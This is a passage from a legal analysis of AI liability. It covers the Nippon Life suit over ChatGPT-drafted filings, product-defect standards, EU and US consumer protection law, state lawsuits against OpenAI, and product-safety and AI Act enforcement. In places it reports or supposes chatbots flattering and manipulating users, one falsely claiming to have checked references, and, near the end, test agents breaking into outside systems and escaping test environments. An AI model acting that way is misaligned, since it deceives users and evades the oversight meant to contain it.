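Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability benefits dispute with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America and signed a release of further claims, and the court permanently dismissed her case. She later became dissatisfied and uploaded her correspondence with her lawyer to ChatGPT. According to *GPT, Esquire*, a Georgetown law journal article, she asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and ChatGPT answered that she was. She dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case herself, filing 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help.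 When the court refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT to bring a new one.

Nippon sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026 to recover its legal costs, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026). Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Zeller in *AI Advisory*.

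Neither warranty law nor product liability law suits Nippon's case. Nippon has no warranty claim over ChatGPT's answers to Dela Torre, because it did not buy them. Product liability doesn't help because nobody was injured, no property was damaged, and Illinois courts follow the economic loss rule. In the EU, Nippon could not use the PLD, because it is a company and because its loss is purely economic.

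In its complaint, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) therefore accuses OpenAI of other wrongs under Illinois law, which do not require physical harm: interfering with the settlement contract, abusing the judicial process and practising law without a licence.

Each of these theories raises its own difficulty. Interference with a contract normally requires the defendant to know about the contract and intentionally persuade someone to break it. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* quotes the complaint's assertion that "ChatGPT was aware of the settlement agreement". But the defendant is OpenAI, and probably nobody there had heard of Dela Torre. For this claim to succeed, the court would have to treat text in a user's conversation as something the company knew, and the program's reply as something the company intended. Abuse of process requires an improper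 purpose, and Dela Torre filed the motions, not OpenAI.

The third theory relates more closely to quality. Licensing rules exist partly to protect the public from incompetent advice, so Nippon is in effect complaining that ChatGPT gave bad legal help. In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). If the judge lets the case continue, Nippon would still have to prove its allegations.

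The limits on liability described in *East River* make some sense here. ChatGPT can help many people write letters and court filings, and answering nearly any of these documents takes somebody's time or money. If OpenAI had to pay whenever a filing turned out to be hopeless, its liability would have no obvious limit. But Nippon never had the chance to negotiate with OpenAI over the risk, a protection the Supreme Court assumed the tanker companies had.

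### Defining a defect as a malfunction

The American Law Institute is drafting principles on civil liability for AI. Like the Restatements, they will not bind courts, but judges may well turn to them when there are few precedents. In July 2026 the project's reporter, the law professor responsible for the drafting, published a proposal to change how courts define a defect in an AI system.

Under the third Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the manufacturer is strictly liable. This test works for an airbag, which a manufacturer designs to inflate when particular sensors detect a crash. If the airbag meets that specification and a passenger is still hurt, it has no manufacturing defect, and the passenger has to challenge the design.

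AI developers often state their safety measures as goals, such as "filter harmful content", so every harmful message that gets through departs from what the developer intended. A company whose filter stops 9,999 of every 10,000 dangerous messages could therefore be strictly liable for the one it missed, while someone hurt by a competitor's chatbot with no filter would have to show that the chatbot's design was unreasonable. The reporter calls this a "perfection tax", because it penalises companies for trying to prevent harm.

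The proposal returns to the second Restatement of 1965, which the reporter reads as a kind of warranty in tort. A product is defective if it malfunctions and performs more dangerously than consumers would expect. A court would ask whether adequately warned consumers would expect a filter to miss a message like that one, and the miss would no longer make the filter defective automatically.

This would favour the claimant in some respects. She could point to what the chatbot did without identifying a flaw in its training or proposing a better design. National Law Review notes that developers may argue that ordinary design analysis does not suit language models, because nobody can trace a particular answer to a specific piece of programming. That argument would be much weaker if courts looked at performance. A warranty in tort also does not depend on a contract, so an "as is" clause would not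 defeat the claim of an injured user or bystander.

The proposal requires the malfunction to involve danger, so software that is merely disappointing would not have a safety defect. The history assistant that invents its sources would remain a matter for contract law, and Nippon's legal bill would most likely remain outside product liability.

American and European law would become more similar because both would judge an AI system by expectations of safety, but they would still treat warnings differently. Under the PLD, a warning cannot by itself make a dangerous product safe, whereas under the proposal, an adequate warning about inherent dangers changes what consumers expect and so can affect whether the product is defective. The effect of such warnings would depend largely on whether courts accepted a line under the chat window as "adequate".

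The main objection is that American courts have already tried the consumer expectations test for product design and largely abandoned it. Sharkey explains that the test suited cases such as an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, where the product differed from its blueprint. The reasons for strict liability seemed weaker when a product worked as designed and the claimant criticised the design, so most courts began to weigh risks against benefits. California still accepts the test, but its supreme court held in 1994 that jurors may use it only where they know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform.

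Most people would agree that a chatbot should never encourage a child to kill himself, and a jury can decide that without an engineer's testimony. It is much less clear how often people expect a chatbot to misjudge a rash or overlook a dangerous combination of medicines. In those cases, jurors would probably want to know how accurate doctors are and what a safer model would cost, so they would again be weighing risks against benefits.

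## When does consumer protection law treat AI behaviour as unfair or deceptive?

If a company advertises a homework chatbot as "approved by child psychologists" when no psychologist has seen it, a consumer authority can order the company to withdraw the claim before any parent subscribes. At that point, nobody has been injured, so there is no product liability claim, and nobody has a contract that the company could have broken. The authority can still act because consumer protection law judges how businesses behave towards consumers, and a practice only has to be likely to mislead or exploit them.

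Consumer protection law is useful for AI failures that give neither an injured person nor a dissatisfied buyer a good claim. But it applies only to what a business does, and it isn't always clear whether a chatbot's behaviour counts as its provider's conduct.

### The European rules

The main European law is *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under Article 3, it applies before, during and after a transaction, so it covers advertisements, sales conversations and obstructive cancellation pages. A commercial practice is anything a trader does, says or leaves out that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. "Product" includes services and digital content, so the directive can apply to a chatbot whether or not it is a product in the narrower sense of the PLD.

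An annex lists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness. A company that falsely advertised a chatbot as a cure for depression would break that rule even if no one believed the claim.

Most AI cases will depend on the more general rules. Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it gives consumers false information, or deceives them with information that is literally true, about certain matters, including a product's risks, its fitness for purpose and the results to expect from it. Leaving out information that the average consumer needs can also be misleading. Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs consumers' freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure someone, even without threats.

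A practice that is neither misleading nor aggressive can still be unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence is roughly the care and honesty people may expect of a trader. According to EU Monitor, a website on EU legislation, the directive gives more protection to consumers who are particularly vulnerable because of their age, naivety or infirmity. If a company sells a companion chatbot to lonely teenagers, a court should therefore consider how the average lonely teenager responds to it.

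Outside the annex, a practice is unfair only if it is likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have made. A transactional decision is one about whether to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, or whether to use a contractual right. The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted the term broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a customer could not find a cheap laptop that an Italian supermarket had advertised. The court held that even the decision to enter a shop is transactional, because it is directly related to the decision to buy. By the same reasoning, downloading a chatbot app or starting a free trial should count.

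Article 3(3) of the directive leaves rules on the health and safety aspects of products unaffected. A consumer authority therefore cannot use the directive to decide how safe a chatbot must be, but it can examine whether the company told the truth about a danger. For example, if a provider calls its chatbot safe for children and the chatbot encourages self-harm, the consumer authority can act on that claim while a safety regulator deals with the danger.

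Under Article 3(3) and recital 9 of the European Union directive, member states are also free to make their own rules on health and safety, even though they generally may not ban commercial practices that the directive allows. A country could try to use this freedom to restrict the marketing of companion chatbots to minors, as countries do with alcohol, as long as the restriction complied with other EU law.

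The directive does not affect contract law either, so an unfair practice does not automatically make a contract void. But since May 2022, consumers harmed by an unfair practice have been entitled to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract.

### The American tests

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

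A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Substantial injury usually means financial loss or a risk to health or safety. A small loss to a large number of people can qualify, but under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional distress ordinarily does not.

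A practice can be unfair without involving a false statement. A company that openly tells customers its chatbot is designed to keep them talking all night may still be treating them unfairly, even though it hasn't deceived them. The company would probably defend itself by pointing to the chatbot's benefits, since a court has to weigh the harm to users who lost sleep against the benefit to those who got help with their homework.

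States have their own laws on unfair and deceptive practices, and some are broader than the federal law. Florida courts have called a practice unfair if it offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". The FTC stopped treating immorality as a separate ground in 1980, so a state attorney general enforcing one of these broader laws may win a case that the FTC would lose.

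### False claims about an AI system

False claims that a company makes about its AI system are plainly the company's own practice, and the FTC has brought several cases over them. DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. An order that became final in February 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was right only 53 per cent of the time on general text. The problem with both products was quality rather than danger, and the FTC could act without waiting for a customer to sue for breach of warranty.

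Vaguer claims are harder to assess, because European and American law both tolerate obvious exaggeration. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". OpenAI can reasonably reply that nobody takes this literally. The complaint also quotes the company's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". A court can test that claim against evidence of how well the safeguards worked, which parents can't easily check for themselves. But the company said only that ChatGPT "helps", which is true if the safeguards usually work.

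Florida also alleges that the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes, although they showed it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, repair cars and manage people's healthcare. A notice under the chat window may come too late to correct the impression the advertisements gave, because users see it only after they have decided to download the app.

### Designs that exploit users

A company also decides how its product works, so an exploitative design will usually be the company's own practice. Suppose Lena, who is 19, tries to cancel a €15 monthly subscription to a companion chatbot. The chatbot replies that it will be frightened and alone without her, and she keeps paying. Keeping a product is a transactional decision, and the message puts pressure on her. To call that pressure undue influence, a court would have to accept that her emotional attachment gives the company a position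 of power. That seems fair, since the company encouraged the attachment and holds a record of everything she has confided, but lawyers more often apply the idea to creditors and their debtors.

The company is clearly responsible for the message if an employee wrote it. If the model produced it by itself because its training rewarded long conversations, the company's claim that nobody intended it would be a weak defence, since the directive does not require intent. The company also chose what to reward and earns €15 a month from the result.

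Under the American unfairness test, the company could argue that Lena could have avoided the loss by pressing "cancel" anyway, but that argument is much weaker if the user is 12.

It is harder to tell exploitation from a pleasant manner, because people generally prefer a friendly chatbot and its friendliness also keeps them talking. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that Florida has asked a court to restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and to stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. The request about prolonging conversations fits the unfairness test reasonably well. The objection to the first person is less convincing, since an adult who reads "I think" in ChatGPT is unlikely to conclude that a person is typing. Florida's argument is stronger for young children, because American law judges a practice aimed at a particular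 group by its effect on that group.

### False statements by the AI system

European law can hold a company responsible for a single wrong answer. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. He cancelled based on that date and received a further bill. The Court of Justice held that one false answer to one customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company did not intend to mislead him and he could have found the correct date himself. The same reasoning seems to apply when a customer service chatbot gives the answer. A shop would likewise be responsible if its chatbot told customers that a kettle boils in three minutes when it takes longer.

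Most false answers from a general chatbot are about the world rather than the company's products. If a research assistant gives the wrong date for a battle, the information is false but doesn't concern a price, a risk or any other matter listed in Article 6. The company's own practice is to supply an unreliable assistant, so the dispute will be about whether the company made clear that the assistant is unreliable. Italy's competition authority took this approach in its cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI.

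Some false answers, however, are about the service itself. Jonas's research assistant might tell him that it has checked every reference in a library catalogue when it has checked none. He would be wrong about what he is paying for, and might renew his subscription as a result. This claim fits Article 6 much better than an invented reference does, and so does a chatbot's claim to be a qualified therapist, because it misrepresents the nature of the service.

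The FTC has become wary of holding companies responsible for what their AI systems write. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed product reviews containing facts the user had not supplied. In December 2025 it set aside its order, finding that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Rytr's customers, not Rytr, would have published any false reviews, so the decision does not settle how the law treats a chatbot that misleads its own user. The Leaflet's *Understanding Sycophantic AI systems* reports that a presidential order in late 2025 directed the FTC to clarify how far its powers extend to AI replies.

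### A misleading answer without a purchase

The directive is least helpful when a chatbot misleads someone who buys nothing. Suppose a free chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that her landlord may keep her €900 deposit, and she gives up her claim. Choosing not to use a contractual right can be a transactional decision, but her right is against the landlord, and the directive seems to concern decisions about the product that the trader promotes or supplies. A court could interpret it more broadly, but that would make providers of free advice answerable for their users' dealings with everybody else, which is probably more than the legislators intended.

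Offering the chatbot for free does not protect the company. Italy's competition authority fined Facebook in 2018 for telling people the service was free without properly explaining that it used their data commercially. The country's highest administrative court upheld that part of the decision in 2021. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the European Commission also counted continued use of a service, such as scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision.

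This gives an authority another argument in the tenant's case. If the chatbot tells her every evening that her legal reasoning is brilliant, and she keeps coming back, the authority can argue that the flattery distorts her decision to continue using it. It would still need evidence that she returned because of the flattery and not because the chatbot was useful. The infringement would be the flattery, so the €900 might not be part of the case.

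An American authority could try the unfairness test, which does not require a purchase. A loss of €900 is substantial, but the tenant could have asked an advice centre, and the same chatbot may have helped many other tenants recover their deposits. A single mistake is therefore unlikely to count as unfair. A finding of unfairness would be more likely if the company knew that its chatbot regularly gave wrong answers about deposits and could have corrected the error cheaply.

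### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else. It can be any kind of decision, including one unrelated to buying.

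The threshold of significant harm excludes much of what consumer law covers. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and take into account how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A suicide after weeks of manipulation would meet the threshold. Lena's €15 would not, at least if she were the only victim. The tenant's €900 might, and would be more likely to if losing it left her unable to rent another home.

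Developers will also rely on the word "purposefully", since few of them set out to build a manipulative chatbot. But the article covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and under recital 29 nobody need have intended the harm. According to the guidelines, an AI system can also learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone having designed them. A developer can still argue that accidental flattery is not a "technique", and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

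The Leaflet suggests that AI systems that "lean into human preferences" might fall under the ban. This is plausible for a chatbot that encourages a man's delusions until he stops taking his medication, but much less plausible for one that overpraises a job application, because the harm is usually small.

Article 5(1)(b) also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. This ban does not require a manipulative or deceptive technique, so it should be easier to apply to products for children, but it has the same threshold of significant harm.

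Neither the directive nor the AI Act covers a chatbot that misleads people in small ways about matters unrelated to any transaction. A user misled about vaccines or her sister's motives may have no claim under either law unless serious harm results.

### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission wants to fill some gaps in consumer law with a Digital Fairness Act. Its review of EU consumer law, published in October 2024, covered the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and found that the law did not deal adequately with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and advertising that exploits personal weaknesses. The Commission estimated the cost to consumers at €7.9 billion a year or more. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026.

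The act is therefore still a plan, and the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on any proposal before it could bind anyone. With a specific rule on addictive design, authorities would not have to argue over whether spending another hour with a chatbot is a transactional decision, but the rule would do less about false answers.

### American states against AI companies

US states have been more active than the FTC. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into the effects of AI chatbots on children, but it uses such inquiries to gather information, not to accuse anyone of breaking the law. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes Kentucky's complaint as a template that other states can adapt to their own consumer protection and privacy laws.

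In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" from chatbots. They wanted the companies to test for such outputs before releasing a model, allow independent audits and notify users who had been exposed to harmful ones. They warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state law. The letter was not binding, but companies that received it will find it harder to deny knowing about the problem.

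Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Its complaint has ten counts.

| Counts | Legal basis | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive conduct, including false claims of safety and reliability |
| 4 | The same law, combined with federal rules on children's privacy | Collecting data from children under 13 without parents' consent |
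| 5–6 | Negligence and gross negligence | Inadequate safety testing and warnings |
| 7–8 | Strict product liability | Dangerous design and failure to warn |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation (against OpenAI only) | False assurances that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers |
| 10 | Public nuisance | Harm to public health and safety |

Only counts 7 and 8 require the state to show that ChatGPT is a product under product liability law. The trade practices law covers any good or service, and the complaint refers to "the services of their ChatGPT product". A lack of payment is no obstacle either, since the state counts users' data as something they give in exchange.

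The trade practices counts also cover both safety and quality. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of offering a chatbot that promotes self-harm and that "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability".

Florida wants the court to prohibit the alleged practices and award damages, including punitive damages. It also seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on how the court counts violations. The state alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT. If the court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million, but if it counted one for each of 40 misleading advertisements, the maximum would be $400,000.

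The case has so far been mostly about procedure. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned it to the Florida courts in September. On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. According to Stan, it would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The restriction on development would go well beyond the usual remedy for a misleading claim, which is an order to stop making it.

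Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states use the same lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages, so the number of suits is weak evidence that the allegations are strong. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, and they make a parallel argument about its claims that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable. Their examples range from encouragement of suicide to bad tax advice. They also allege that some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion manipulate users into spending more time with ChatGPT.

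OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it wanted rules "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). According to OpenAI, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures are relevant to the benefits a court must weigh under an unfairness test. But they are weak evidence about the small number of teenagers who talk to ChatGPT for hours, and they don't show whether the company's safety claims were false.

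More states have sued since. Texas sued OpenAI under its deceptive trade practices law on 23 October. The state wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models, according to Smalley (2026), *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. California's November suit over a break-in by OpenAI's agents also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Companies have reason to take such cases seriously even before a court rules, since Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by nearly every state.

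Oregon's suit of 17 November shows how much a consumer protection claim can differ from a claim for injury. The state accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children and demands at least $2.035 billion. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said in OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit. Parents who sue over a child's death have to prove that the chatbot caused it. Oregon mainly has to prove that OpenAI misrepresented its product, for example by showing that the teenage version of ChatGPT did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide. But the state will find it harder to justify $2 billion in compensation without showing what losses the misrepresentation caused the people of Oregon.

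## Which regulators can order an unsafe AI product to be fixed or withdrawn?

The states suing OpenAI have to persuade a judge before they can force a change to ChatGPT. A product safety regulator can often act sooner. It can demand a company's test results, order a fix or take a product off the market, even if no injured person has brought a claim and no advertisement was misleading. But each regulator covers only certain products and kinds of harm.

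Suppose a company sells a chatbot app that coaches people on losing weight. The app advises a fifteen-year-old girl in Cork to fast for a week, and she ends up in hospital. Her family can consider a claim under the Product Liability Directive (PLD), but a lawsuit may take years, and the app could be giving other teenagers the same advice in the meantime.

### Risk in European safety law

The main European law for such a case is the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024. Article 3 defines a product as any item that a business supplies, free or for payment, and that consumers are meant or likely to use, whether or not it connects to other items. A product that is not safe is "dangerous". A risk is "serious" if it requires rapid intervention by the authorities, even if its effects are not immediate, so a chatbot that harms its users gradually over several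 months could pose a serious risk.

The regulation protects consumers' health and safety, and recital 19 cites the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. Under recital 23, an assessment of a digitally connected product should consider the risk to mental health, especially children's. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), a product should not harm people's cognitive abilities or cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep.

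This is broader than the PLD, which compensates psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. An app that keeps thousands of children awake and anxious could therefore count as dangerous under the regulation even if none of them could claim compensation. But the regulation is narrower in that it does not protect property or data for their own sake. If a household AI agent deletes family photographs, the owner may have a claim under the PLD, but the safety authority has no reason to act.

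Article 6 lists what companies and authorities must consider when assessing a product's safety. For AI, the most relevant items are cybersecurity, the effect of connected products and the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The manufacturer must analyse the risks before launch and keep the documentation for ten years. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) concludes from the guidelines that even a low-risk product with AI needs continuous assessment because its risks may change.

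### Does the regulation cover a chatbot app?

The PLD expressly lists software as a product, but the safety regulation does not. Lawyers generally accept that software inside a device counts as a product if it affects the device's safety. They disagree about standalone software, such as an app downloaded to a phone.

Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software* describes an earlier consensus that the regulation was about physical products. In November 2024, about two weeks before the regulation took effect, the European Commission said in a set of published answers that it also covers software. The law firm Cooley called this position controversial in *European Commission* (2024). The Commission's 2025 guidelines go further, giving chatbots as an example of a product.

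The words "any item" support the Commission's reading. So does Article 6(1)(c), which refers to "non-embedded items" that change how a product works, because software is the most obvious example. Recital 166 of the AI Act also describes the General Product Safety Regulation as a safety net for product-related AI systems that are not high-risk.

The case for the narrow reading rests mainly on the regulation's history. During the negotiations, some legislators wanted to add standalone software, and Project DisCo's *No, standalone software isn't a "product"* objected to giving software and fountain pens the same safety obligations. The final text does not mention standalone software, so Taylor Wessing considers the Commission's view questionable. Several duties, such as putting the manufacturer's postal address on the product or its packaging, also make more sense for physical goods. Recital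 17 excludes services, so chatbot companies can argue, as under the PLD, that they only provide a service.

The wide reading seems to fit the regulation's purpose better, since advice from an app can put someone in hospital. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, a company ordered to withdraw a chatbot will have a serious argument for challenging the order.

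### From an accident to a recall

If the wide reading is correct, Article 20 requires the slimming coach's manufacturer to notify the Irish authorities without undue delay once it knows that its app caused the girl's illness. It must do so through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway. This duty applies to deaths and to serious effects on health, including temporary ones. On that reading, if the company has reason to believe that the app is dangerous, it must also correct the fault immediately, inform consumers and alert the authorities in every member state where it supplied the app.

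If the company does nothing, a market surveillance authority can order a fix, a withdrawal or a recall. It can also order an online marketplace to remove an offer within two working days. Cooley understands the Commission to mean that app stores can count as marketplaces. Removing an app from the stores may be the quickest way to protect new users, but it doesn't protect people who already have the app.

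When the risk is serious, the member state has four working days to report the measure through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. The Commission has another four working days to check the report and pass it on. Authorities in other member states must then presume the product is dangerous, and they report back on what action they take. If a serious risk can be dealt with only at EU level, the Commission can itself restrict or ban the product throughout the EU.

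Safety Gate alerts typically concern physical or chemical hazards. STC's *Recall Summary* (2026) includes an Irish alert from April 2026 about a Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that children look after. The alert was about a missing warning against mixing old and new batteries, not children's attachment to the pet.

In a recall, the company must contact every customer it can identify. It must title the notice "Product safety recall" and avoid words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", which might make the danger seem smaller. It must normally let customers choose between at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement, or a refund of at least the price paid. For the slimming coach, a repair would be an update and a refund would be €60.

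A recall doesn't suit a chatbot very well, because users have nothing to return. But a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for all users at once, whereas many owners of a dangerous kettle miss or ignore the recall notice.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own system of incident reports. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

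- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition covers some harms that the product safety regulation leaves out, notably discrimination and damage to property. The word "indirectly" also seems to cover harm that results from someone's own decision, such as the girl's decision to follow the slimming coach's advice.

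The general duty to report incidents, in Article 73, applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists in surgery. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted.

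The slimming coach is probably not high-risk, so its provider would have no duty to report the girl's illness under Article 73, even though the illness fits the definition of a serious incident. The provider would then have to file only an accident report under the product safety regulation, and only if the wide reading is correct.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duty to report applies only to high-risk systems,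 so it will presumably have little practical effect before these dates.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the EU's AI Act. Under Article 79, they can investigate any AI system they have good reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the act's rules, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. This power is more limited for ordinary chatbots, because few of the act's rules apply to them apart from the bans in Article 5 and a duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. A chatbot can therefore give dangerous advice without breaking any rule that a national authority could enforce under Article 79.

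### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind most chatbots. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the omnibus also made the office solely responsible for AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, with exceptions such as AI in products that have their own safety laws. OpenAI built both ChatGPT and its models, so the AI Office supervises ChatGPT. If the slimming coach's company bought access to another company's model, national authorities still supervise the app.

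The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025 and do not depend on the postponed rules for high-risk systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the systemic risks the Commission names include loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

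The EU AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information under Article 91. If the information isn't enough, it can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, and it can ask for access to the model and its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

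### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first requested information from companies. On 1 September 2026 it announced that it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report.

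As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to begin in December or January.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, so the companies can argue that the act did not apply because the agents were being tested.

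The Commission has two possible answers. The first is that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and the agents broke into real computers. But the act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody had planned these break-ins. The second answer is probably better. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use, and that wording would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc mentions a similar argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument should be easier to make about a model already on sale when the company tested it than about one no customer had ever used.

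### Three American agencies

The United States has no general safety law for AI. Different agencies regulate different types of dangerous products, and three of these agencies are the most relevant to AI.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for most household goods, including the Zwilling kettles with the loose handles. A company must notify the CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The CPSC can order the company to repair or replace the product or refund the price, but only after a formal hearing, so it negotiates most recalls. The statute defines a consumer product as an "article", which clearly includes a smart kettle and its software, but it is much less clear that an app on its own qualifies. The agency has also dealt mainly with physical dangers such as burns, choking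 and falls.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Unlike the other two agencies, it usually has to authorise products that pose more than a low risk before they can be sold. Developers of AI software can get certain future changes approved in advance, so they don't need a new authorisation for each one. Manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause either.

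Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use, which the FDA judges largely from the company's claims. An app sold for detecting melanoma is a device. Under a 2016 law, software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not. The slimming coach's advice to fast for a week would be equally dangerous whatever its maker promised, but the maker needs to deal with the FDA if it promises to treat obesity, and probably doesn't if it promises only to help people lose a few kilos.

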